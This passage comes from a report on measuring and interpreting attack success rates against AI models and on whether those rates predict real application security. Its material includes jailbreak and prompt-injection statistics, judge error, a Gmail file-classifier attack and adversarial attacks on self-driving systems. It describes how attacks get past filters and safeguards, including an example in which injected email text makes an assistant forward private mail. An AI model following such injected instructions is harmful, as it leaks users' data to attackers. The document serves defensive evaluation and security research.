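where *C* and α depend on the model, attack, judge and set of requests. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by the same factor. For Claude Opus 4.5, this share fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. If the pattern continued, about 21% would survive 1,000 attempts, for a success rate of 79%. Two points are very little to go on, so this is only a rough illustration.

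Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, with three jailbreak methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed rate as its true rate, was off by 12.0 points. Its estimates are too low because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

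Their results also show that the best attack can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that adds strings written by a trained model succeeded more often on the first attempt, but an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, one of the judges scored the random changes as successful on 92.6% of requests and the trained attack on 75.2%.

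The formula assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure, as the attackers in the previous section do, may succeed considerably more often than the formula predicts.

### Zero successes and small counts

If an attack never succeeds in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 1%. This is because, at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. For other sample sizes with no successes, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

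The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 with safeguards succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. This is a good result, but it is compatible with one success in every 50 scenarios.

The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. After 6,000 failed prompt injections, it would be as low as 0.05%. Discussing a test with that many failures, the software developer Willison (2026) warned that they don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Such an attacker draws from a different set of attacks, and the 6,000 trials may provide no information about that set.

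Repetition can also make a sample look larger than it is. If the 300 trials are 30 prompts sent ten times each, and each prompt gives the same result every time, the tester has learned about only 30 prompts, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

An attack success rate above zero also needs a confidence interval. If an attack succeeds in 6 of 300 trials against one model, the rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If it succeeds in 12 of 300 trials against a second model, the rate is 4%, with an interval from about 2.1% to 6.9%. The second rate is twice the first, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

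### Judge errors

A judge can call a harmless response harmful (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses and misses 20% of harmful ones. The expected reported rate is

0.80 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 1.6% + 2.9% ≈ 4.5%.

Only about a third of the reported successes are real. If the developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 3.8%, and a model that resisted every attack would still have a reported rate of 3%. At high rates, the same judge undercounts successes, so a true rate of 50% appears as 41.5%.

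A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate of 2% by subtracting the false-positive rate from the reported rate and dividing by 0.77, the difference between 80% and 3%. But a tester who wrongly puts the false-positive rate at 4% gets 0.7%. When successes are rare, it is safer to have people check every success the judge reports, along with a sample of the responses it didn't flag.

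Real judges can be much worse than the one in this example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose language models instructed to grade the responses. People labeled 45% of the responses harmful. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

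| Judge | Share of flagged responses that were harmful | Share of harmful responses flagged | Attack success rate the judge would report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Researchers could thus report the same responses as a 53% or a 3% success rate. Gao's study is a single-author preprint, and better instructions or larger models might have produced more accurate judgments. The study still shows why researchers who report a success rate should measure their judge's accuracy.

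Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This works only if the tester measures precision on the same kind of data, as Gao also advises. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in the study. If it did the same in a test with a true rate of 2%, the reported rate would be nearly 18%, and multiplying by a precision of 83.5% would still give about 15%. The classifier might flag a smaller share of harmless responses in such a test, since many of them would be obvious refusals.

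*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* compares six judges with the majority vote of three experts. A rule-based judge wrongly flagged 23% of harmless responses, while a small trained classifier missed 74% of jailbreaks. The paper prioritizes a low false positive rate, even if this lowers the reported success rates of all attacks. This makes sense when successes are rare. At a true rate of 2%, each percentage point of false positives adds almost one point to the reported rate, while missing a fifth of the harmful responses removes only 0.4 points.

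Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found even lower accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five attack methods. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges they tested were often close to 50% accurate. That figure probably understates the judges' accuracy on a complete test, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. The paper also contradicts itself on how many of the 6,642 responses were harmful, giving 1,437 of them as 78% when the correct share is 22%.

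Repeated sampling can inflate an attack success rate, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless response by mistake. Schwinn and colleagues found this with Best-of-N, an attack that makes many attempts with small random changes. On one model, it appeared to be the most effective attack, but it was the least effective after they corrected for false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, independently each time, a model that never produces anything harmful has a 95% chance of appearing to fail within 100 attempts. Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding judges is less reliable, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong.

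Using the same judge for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with the same true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from the first model, the measured rate is 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% for the second, the measured rate is 60%. They also cite a case where changing the judge reversed a ranking. A jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a language-model judge.

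A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies this randomness together with that of the attacked model's responses. It cites Fraser and colleagues, who found that testers need several complete runs to estimate how much a safety score varies.

### The best of several attacks

Suppose a tester tries ten attacks on the same 100 cases, and each attack has a true success rate of 10%. Chance moves each measured rate up or down by about three percentage points. If the results are independent, the highest of the ten will average about 15%. A tester who picks out that attack and reports only its result will, on average, overstate its true success rate by about half. On 100 new cases, the same attack would average 10%.

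"Best of ten" can also mean that a case counts as broken if any of the ten attacks works on it, as in AutoAttack. If the attacks were independent, that rate would be 65%, but it measures something different from the 15%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" for both measures.

Testers can avoid the selection effect by using one set of cases to choose their attacks and another to measure the success rate. CAISI did this in AgentDojo, the test environment for agents, by developing attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some of the office tasks and testing them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. CAISI still picked the strongest attack in each group, so a small selection effect remains, but it could hardly explain a 70-point difference. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging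 and banking environments.

### Target behaviours and harmless requests

The requests in a test may be less harmful than its title suggests. Chu and colleagues tested models with 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one request in the adult category is for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. They also judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline.

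When a test set includes harmless requests and counts answers to them as successful attacks, a model scores better by refusing too much. Suppose 30 of 100 test requests are harmless. A model that answers those 30 and refuses the other 70 gets an attack success rate of 30%. A model that refuses all 100 gets 0%, although it is no better at resisting the harmful ones. A low rate therefore needs to come with a second figure, such as the share of clearly harmless requests the model refuses or, for an agent, the share of ordinary tasks it completes.

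Categories are hard to compare for a similar reason. If a model fails more often on requests about adult content than on requests about crime, the adult-content requests may simply have been easier to grant.

An average over several behaviours can also hide the one that matters most. The 57% in CAISI's test covers five injected tasks, from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Success rates varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious script, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer, had a high success rate. The data-theft task succeeded less often but would still be very serious.

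The setting has just as large an effect, so Claude Opus 4.6 has no single attack success rate. It failed within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time when it operated a graphical interface, but never failed in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

### What a report must state

Developers' reports differ widely in what they include. VentureBeat compared developers' documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic's gave prompt-injection results for four settings and for several numbers of attempts, while Google's gave none.

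Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that the requests are really harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and jailbreak method. Together with the calculations above, this suggests a minimum for any published rate:

1. **Model:** its version, system prompt and sampling settings, including temperature, and any safeguards that were on.
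2. **Attacker:** their knowledge, access and budget, and whether they adapted the attacks to this model.
3. **Targets:** the forbidden behaviours, how the tester chose them, and a separate rate for each important kind.
4. **Unit:** what counts as a case and as an attempt, how many attempts each case received, and whether one success was enough.
5. **Counts:** the numbers of successes and cases, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated use of the same cases.
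6. **Judge:** who or what decided, and its false-positive and false-negative rates against human labels on this model's responses to these attacks.
7. **Selection:** how many attacks the tester tried, and whether the rate comes from cases that played no part in choosing among them.
8. **Usefulness:** how often the model refused harmless requests or failed ordinary tasks under the same settings.

Reporting only "30% attack success" for the model in the email assistant would leave out nearly all of this. A fuller report might say that 60 of 200 wordings (30%, 95% confidence interval 24% to 37%) made the model issue the forwarding command. The tester tried each wording once, with no safeguards and at the default temperature, and took all the wordings from a published collection without adapting them. A text search scored the outputs, and a person checked all 60 hits and a sample of the rest.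 With the same settings, the model completed 95 of 100 ordinary email tasks. Every attack used the same invoice email and the same goal, so the interval does not cover other emails or goals.

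## When a model's result predicts an application's security

In the email assistant example, 60 of 200 wordings made the bare model issue the forwarding command. The company that runs the assistant needs a different figure, namely how often an outsider could steal a password-reset message. The first figure predicts the second only if five premises hold:

1. The test attacks were as strong as the ones real attackers will use.
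2. The perturbation set (for a language model, the set of allowed inputs) matches what real attackers can do.
3. A wrong output leads to harm, and an acceptable one does not.
4. The company deploys the same configuration that the tester attacked.
5. The parts around the model give attackers no other way in.

When a premise is false, the model's score can look too good or too bad.

| False premise | How a good score misleads | How a bad score misleads |
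| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Attack strength | Real attackers adapt and succeed where the test attacks failed | The tester had knowledge or queries that real attackers lack |
| 2. Possible inputs | Real attackers make changes that the test excluded | The test allowed changes that nobody can make in practice |
| 3. Harm | Errors too small for the test to count still cause harm | Another part of the application corrects or ignores the wrong output |
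| 4. Configuration | The deployed version is weaker, for instance after further training | The deployed version has a filter that the tester left out |
| 5. Other routes | Attackers get in without fooling the model | It cannot, because another route only makes things worse |

The first premise often fails in tests of language models. For example, static attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 5% of the time, but attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time. Testing the other premises requires examining whole applications, which researchers have done much less often. Most of the evidence here comes from one email service and from self-driving cars, many of them simulated.

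### The file-type model in Gmail

Gmail scans attachments for malware, but its most thorough scanners are slow and specialise in particular file types, such as PDFs or Windows programs. Gmail therefore first identifies each file's type, partly with a small neural network called Magika, whose code and parameters Google has published. If an attacker gets Magika to misidentify a malicious PDF as another type of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it. Magika's developers had said that they did not design it to resist attacks.

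In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked Magika in three stages, each closer to a real attack. Most of them worked at Google.

In the first stage, the researchers attacked Magika's model alone, using 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types it recognised. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method that computes jailbreak strings, to choose bytes instead of words. Changing 5 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. So few were enough partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, however long the file is. At this stage the researchers ignored whether the altered files still opened, so some of these successes would be useless to an attacker.

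The second stage allowed only changes that kept the file's format valid, such as edits to comments that no program displays. The researchers tried this on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word. They now needed to change 13 bytes to reach 90%, and they reached 100% with no byte limit. A realistic perturbation set therefore made the attack slightly harder but did not prevent it.

In the third stage, the researchers sent a malicious PDF between their own Gmail accounts, with the Gmail team's permission. It arrived, but this required more than fooling Magika. Gmail also checks file extensions, and it appears to send anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The researchers therefore had to remove the extension, which may make a recipient less likely to open the file. They also had to get past older, rule-based file-type checks, and they started from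 a sample that popular antivirus programs did not recognise.

The paper gives no failure rate for Gmail, though a hurried reader could mistake the 90% figure for one because the abstract mentions it in the same sentence as the delivery of malware. To measure Gmail's failure rate, a tester would have to send many malicious files twice, once altered and once unaltered, with the extension removed both times. The difference between the two delivery rates would show how much the attack on Magika contributes. The single delivery was enough to prove that the route existed and to justify closing it.

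The fourth premise held unusually well in this case. The researchers suspected that Gmail was running the published version of Magika and confirmed it by submitting several samples and comparing the behaviour. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to one part of Gmail's security.

Retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters private helped only a little. Ten-byte attacks developed on one substitute model still fooled the private copy 35% of the time, and attackers could raise that rate by training more substitutes. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%, a large drop for a service that handles billions of emails.

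Google's deployed defence scrambles the bytes with one round of AES (a standard encryption method) and a secret key before the model reads them. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

This result, too, describes the model and not Gmail as a whole, and it covers only attacks built on substitute models. The researchers acknowledge that someone who has the key, or who can query the deployed model many times, could do better. An attacker could also change more than 50 bytes, since most common binary formats leave room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file. The researchers wanted Magika to stop being the weakest part of the system, not to be fully robust, and they have probably achieved that against attackers who rely on the published version.

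### Attacks that fool the model but not the car

Researchers can use a driving simulator to measure both the vision model's output and whether the car then breaks a traffic rule. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* for three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide STOP signs from object detectors. They filmed the printed signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each of four detectors missed them at each distance. They then used these rates to simulate a car with tracking, planning and control software.

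The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates between 5.2% and 71.2% when the detectors were tested alone. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph and never drove past a STOP sign.

The averages had hidden the effect of distance. Most of the attacks worked best when the sign was far away, but the car only has to detect the sign before coming within braking distance, about 15 metres at 30 mph. One attack had an overall success rate of 53.1%, yet between 15 and 20 metres the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracking software also keeps tracking an object after the detector misses it. With the settings of Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, it drops the object only after six consecutive misses. If each frame has an independent 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all of any six given frames is less than one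 in a million.

In other cases the rest of the software overrides the model's output. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving agents from a public competition by placing adversarial patches in a simulated town. Some patches were designed to steer the car out of its lane. On two agents, TCP and NEAT, these patches made the model plan the wrong path, but the cars stayed in their lanes. TCP has a rule that steers towards the next GPS point when the model's plan is too far from it. When the researchers switched the rule off, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its rules, probably because of the controller that converts planned paths into steering commands. The researchers calculated that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's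 locations.

Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. The GPS rules correct only the direction of travel, so they don't prevent a model from braking when it shouldn't.

Tests on commercial cars gave similar results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that its signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four popular car models, in 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model. The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. However, some sign-recognition functions failed every time, including one for which the original paper had reported an attack success rate below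 20%.

Part of the explanation may be that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, and a hiding attack works 90% of the time at each, the attack must work all ten times, which happens only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. When the researchers rescored older attacks to allow for this memory, some with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. But memory cannot account for the whole gap on the road. The researchers had no access to the cars' own models, so some attacks may have failed because they did not transfer to those models.

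### Attacks designed for the whole system

A car that never runs a STOP sign in such a test may still be insecure, because the attackers designed their patterns to fool a detector rather than the whole car. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks for the car, concentrating on the distances at which a missed sign matters and the sizes at which the sign appears to an approaching camera.

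| Detector | Detector success, original attack | Detector success, redesigned attack | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The table leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes missed the sign without any attack. On average, the attacks' success rate against the detectors rose by 18 percentage points, while the violation rate rose from zero to about 72%. Nobody could have predicted the rise in violations from the rise in success against the detectors. The redesigned attack on YOLO v2 caused violations more often than it fooled the detector, because the tracker drops the sign after a few missed frames and the attack doesn't have to work on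 the rest.

Some attacks cause harm without being redesigned. A printed T-shirt that hides pedestrians from object detectors led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82%. On YOLO v2, the original shirt hid the pedestrian in 86% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres, where the STOP-sign attacks had mostly been weaker.

The most severe results come from driving agents in which one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path, leaving fewer separate parts to catch an error. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the camera images of two such agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, with blur, false objects or coloured strips. They scored each drive from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's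 from 74 to 1.5. Interfuser generally lost less than Transfuser under the other attacks, and Sahu and colleagues attribute this to its safety controller.

These numbers are erratic, though, and come from a single 1,130-metre route. Interfuser scored only 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and some attacks raised its score to 100. Coloured strips on every fourth frame left Transfuser's score at 100 in one setting, while the same strips on every eleventh frame cut it to 21.6. The experiment shows that an attack on the cameras can ruin a whole drive, but one route is not enough to estimate how often. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that reason in language, handles this variation better. It subtracts the deviation seen in an unattacked drive and counts an attack as successful only if the excess lasts for several steps.

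A model test can also miss harm because each error is too small to count. Some experimental cars share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack in which one of these cars sends altered data that shifts another car's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame. The shifted car is still detected at almost the right place, and existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. Over successive frames, the receiving car's tracking and prediction software interpreted the shifts as a lane change that was not happening. In simulated drives, this caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. When a car really was approaching, shifting its apparent position the other way increased the risk of collision in 40% of scenarios.

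Whether an error becomes an accident also depends on the traffic. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, notes that a tracking error can cause an accident only if it concerns an object close to the victim vehicle and interacting with it. A deployer therefore cannot calculate a car's failure rate by multiplying the model's by a standard factor. Among the STOP-sign attacks alone, the right factor ranged from zero to more than one.

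### The same attacks with and without safeguards

The fourth premise fails whenever a deployer adds a safeguard that the tester left out. A paired test accounts for this by measuring the same model with the safeguard off and then on. The table lists pairs of results from the driving study and the language-model tests described earlier.

| System | Safeguard | Attack | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
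| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser safeguards | Adaptive attacker, 129 browser scenarios | 3.70% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard filter | Search for prompt injections | 100% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PromptGuard filter | Search for prompt injections | 75% | 75% |
| TCP driving agent | GPS rules | Steering patch | Car leaves its lane | Car stays in its lane |

Each pair says more than either of its results would alone. The result with the safeguard off, for instance, would make TCP look defenceless.

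Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5, with and without safeguards, are the clearest such pair from a developer's own documents. They support the claim that the safeguards helped, but they are weak evidence of how many attacks the safeguards would miss, because the model alone already resisted most attacks and left few to stop. If only five attacks had succeeded against the model alone, for example, stopping all five would be consistent with safeguards that miss up to 45% of such attacks. Testers can measure a filter better by putting it in front of a weak model or giving it a large set of attacks already known to work.

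Paired tests can also overstate how well a safeguard works. If the tester develops attacks on the bare model and then replays them with the filter on, none of those attacks was designed to get past the filter. The replay correctly measures how much the filter helps against those attacks. To find out how the application would hold up against an attacker who knows about both the model and the filter, the tester has to search for attacks again with the filter on, as the researchers did with PIGuard and PromptGuard.

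### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a tester has separate results for a model and a filter but has never tested them together. Of 1,000 attacks, 200 beat the model (20%), and the filter misses 100 (10%). An attack causes harm only if it gets past both. The two results are compatible with very different outcomes:

| Outcome | Independent failures | Greatest possible overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
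| Gets past the filter and beats the model | 20 | 100 |
| Beats the model, but the filter stops it | 180 | 100 |
| Gets past the filter, but the model resists | 80 | 0 |
| Both would stop it | 720 | 800 |

If 200 of 1,000 attacks beat the model and 100 get past the filter, the share that does both depends on how much the two groups overlap. If the failures are independent, the share is 20% × 10% = 2%. It is zero if the filter catches all 200 attacks that beat the model. The maximum is 10%, reached if every attack that the filter misses also beats the model, because the filter stops the other 900.

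The tester needs the filter's miss rate on the attacks that beat the model. If 20% of attacks beat the model and the filter misses 30% of those, the joint rate, the share that get past both, is 20% × 30% = 6%. The filter's miss rate on these attacks can be higher or lower than its overall miss rate. Text garbled enough to get past a filter may be too garbled for the model to follow, which would keep the joint rate low. But if the developers trained the model and the filter on the same old attacks, both may fail against the same new ones.

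Layers are more likely to fail independently when they rely on different information. TCP's rule works because it uses GPS, which a patch on the road cannot change. A permission check based only on who is logged in has the same advantage over a second language model that reads the same hostile email.

Even a correctly measured joint rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. Someone targeting both layers will design new attacks rather than pick at random from the same 1,000, and the share of those new attacks that would succeed is unknown. PromptGuard made no difference to the search attack on GPT-5 Mini, however well it may do on a fixed collection of attacks.

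The joint rate also leaves out how the filter can help detect an attacker. The filter would block about 45 of every 50 attempts, and a deployer who monitors blocked attempts could close the attacker's account long before the fiftieth.

The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, which was not true in Gmail. Magika decides which scanner examines a file, so a mistake by Magika can cause the next layer to fail. Multiplying Magika's failure rate by the PDF scanner's would understate the risk of this attack, because the PDF scanner never receives the file.

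### Ways in that bypass the model

A model's robustness score cannot rule out attacks on other parts of the application. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested several attacks on two small research vehicles that follow a road by camera. In one attack, they changed the steering commands after the model had produced its output, so even a perfectly robust model would not have prevented it. The vehicle consistently steered wrongly, although the model had processed the real image and its output was unaltered. The attack needed almost no extra computing power.

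Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software, which a real attacker would have to do first. Their experiment therefore gives little evidence of how likely the attack is. But it does mean that a buyer who wants to know whether someone can take over the steering also needs to find out who can send commands to the motors.

The same design decision can make an application more secure than its model against one attack and less secure against another. Shared sensor data helps a car detect hidden objects, but it also gives Zhang and colleagues' attacker a way in that a car relying on its own sensors would not. The memory that protects commercial cars from attacks that hide signs makes false signs more dangerous, because an attacker has to make the car register a false sign only once. With ten chances and a 10% success rate at each, the attacker succeeds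 at least once 65% of the time.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that safety does not belong to the model itself. They describe the opposite view as an assumption so common that people rarely state it. They say it explains why companies invest in attacking their own models before release, why researchers try so hard to repair models' refusals, and why some campaigners want to restrict open models. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

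The best argument for their position is that harm often depends on facts the model does not have. A request for a polite email asking a colleague to open the attached invoice reads the same whether it comes from an accountant or a thief. A model would be useless in an office if it refused all such requests, but granting them would help some thieves. Whoever runs the mail server can check the sender and the attachment, and is in a much better position to stop the fraud.

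The driving studies support this argument. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, one redesigned pattern against YOLO v5 caused no violations at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph (the 10% in the table above came from a further adjustment). The model and pattern stayed the same, so the car's speed caused the difference in harm. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering has always assessed systems in their context of use, including road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety. Work on large general-purpose models is mostly "upstream" because it examines what a model might do in any application.

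A second argument, summed up in the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, is that criminals usually have easier ways to get what they want than an optimisation method. The phishing pages described earlier fit this argument well. Nasr and colleagues concede in the Gmail paper that there are very few known cases of anyone using gradients to harm a production system. If the argument is right, spending on permissions, monitoring and account checks might protect more people than spending on making a model resist gradient attacks.

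The Gmail case weakens this argument but does not refute it. Nasr and colleagues present it as a case where an attacker *should* use gradients, because the model's parameters were public and disguising malware by hand is laborious. But the attackers were researchers, and they report no criminals doing the same. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, though, because a deployer who sees a misclassified file cannot easily tell how its author chose the bytes. The slogan matters less for language models, because the most successful attacks on them come from people and search programs that don't need gradients.

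The case for testing models is strongest where the developer cannot rely on anyone else to provide protection, as when the model's parameters are published or its deployers are unknown. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but rejects its blanket conclusion. Some measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its context of use, and someone has to decide case by case which is better.

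The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A tester can measure a model's robustness against a stated set of attacks, while security depends on the application, its users and its attackers. The two sides still disagree about how often robustness is a useful guide to security, and that depends on the harm. When the harm is a forwarded email or a missed STOP sign, several other parts of the application can prevent it, so the model's score is a poor predictor. When the harm is the text itself, such as working instructions for a weapon, and anyone can download the model, there may be no other safeguard, so the score may be a better predictor.

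In that situation the third premise needs little defence, and the fifth hardly matters, because an attacker who already has the model needs no other way in. The fourth is still doubtful, because a user can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. A test of the unmodified model then shows the developer only the minimum that attackers can get from it, and only for the attacks the tester thought of.

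## Turning test results into recommendations for deployers

If 1% of hostile inputs in an intrinsic test produce the output the attacker wanted, whether that rate is acceptable depends on what each application does with the output. A deployer could be justified in releasing one product almost unchanged and holding back another with the same rate.

### What a deployer can do with an intrinsic result

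A deployer can use the result to compare models tested with the same attacks under the same conditions, to detect when a new version is weaker than the old one, and to estimate how many bad outputs the safeguards will have to handle. The result doesn't measure the product's failure rate, because the test excluded the safeguards and all attacks that bypass the model. A good score also doesn't justify removing a permission check.

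A test result applies only to the exact model tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes Gray Swan benchmark results for three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A deployer who reads Sol's result and then builds on Luna would face more than twice the attack success rate they expected.

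### Five steps from a score to advice

A tester can get from a score to advice in five steps:

1. State the tested threat model in terms the deployer can compare with their own attackers. For the email assistant, this might be "an outsider who can send any text, knows nothing about the model and tries each wording once".
2. List what the test left out, such as attachments, other languages, attacks spread over several emails and attackers who adapt. The deployer should treat each item as unknown, not as safe.
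3. Assume that the model will sometimes fail, even if it never failed in the test. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reports.
4. For each use, follow a bad output until it reaches someone who loses something by it. The tester asks which software acts on the output, with whose access rights, who would notice, and whether anyone could undo the damage.
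5. Recommend controls in proportion to that damage, how often it would happen and what the control costs. Removing a permission that nobody uses costs almost nothing, so it makes sense even against a rare attack. A confirmation step that interrupts every employee all day needs a much better reason.

After the deployer has added the controls, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends calculating the risk that remains and testing the fixed system again.

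### One result in three deployments

Suppose three deployers each receive 10,000 hostile inputs a day, and 1% of attacks on each model succeed. Each deployer should expect about 100 successful attacks a day. One product summarises documents and has no tools. Another is the email assistant, which has permission to send. The third is a classifier in a security scanner that identifies each file's type and chooses which specialised scanner examines it. An attack on either language model succeeds when the model follows a planted instruction, while an attack on the classifier succeeds when a malicious file gets the wrong type.

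| | Summariser | Email assistant | File classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each success means | Someone reads a manipulated summary | The assistant tries to send private mail to an outsider | A malicious file may miss the scanner that would have caught it |
| Permissions | Read only the chosen document and display plain text | While handling an outsider's email, read only messages that the outsider already has | Add scans, but never cancel one that another check calls for |
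| Confirmation | None | For every message to an outside address, showing the recipient and full text | None |
| Rate limits | Low priority | Limit the emails it handles from each unknown sender | Limit how many files an outsider can test |
| Monitoring | Compare a sample of summaries with the originals | Alert on every blocked attempt to send | Run all scanners on a random sample |
| Deploy? | Yes, if people can check the original | For drafting only, until the read limit passes an end-to-end test | Yes, but not as the only reason to skip a scan |

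The summariser takes no actions, so a confirmation step would have nothing to confirm, and the summariser can do harm only through the effect of its text on a reader. If employees use the summaries to decide which documents to read in full, 100 bad summaries a day may be tolerable. Keeping the summaries in plain text limits the damage, because live links or images could lead the reader to a fake login page or send data out.

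The advice changes if another program acts on the summaries, for instance by ranking suppliers' bids. The summariser can then cause actions, much as if it had been given a tool. The errors would also be concentrated in the bids of dishonest suppliers, because they plant the instructions there. A hundred manipulated summaries among a million would be an error rate of only 0.01%, but all of them could favour those suppliers. A company shouldn't deploy the summariser for this purpose unless a person also reads the bids.

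For the email assistant, a confirmation step alone is not enough. If employees approve 5% of malicious forwarding commands without reading them, 100 such commands a day would cause five leaks a day, or about 1,800 a year. Switching to a model against which attacks succeed half as often would still leave about 900. To get down to one expected leak a year, the safeguards would have to stop all but one of 36,500 malicious commands. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test in which they stopped about 110,000 such commands without a miss.

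Limiting the assistant's permission to read messages avoids this problem. While it handles the outsider's email, it should be able to open only messages that the outsider sent or received. It then can't open the password-reset message, whatever the model outputs. Letting the assistant write only to people already in the conversation would not help, because the outsider started the conversation. The drawback of the read limit is that replies can't draw on the employee's calendar or older mail. A tester can check the limit by calling the read function directly, without the model.

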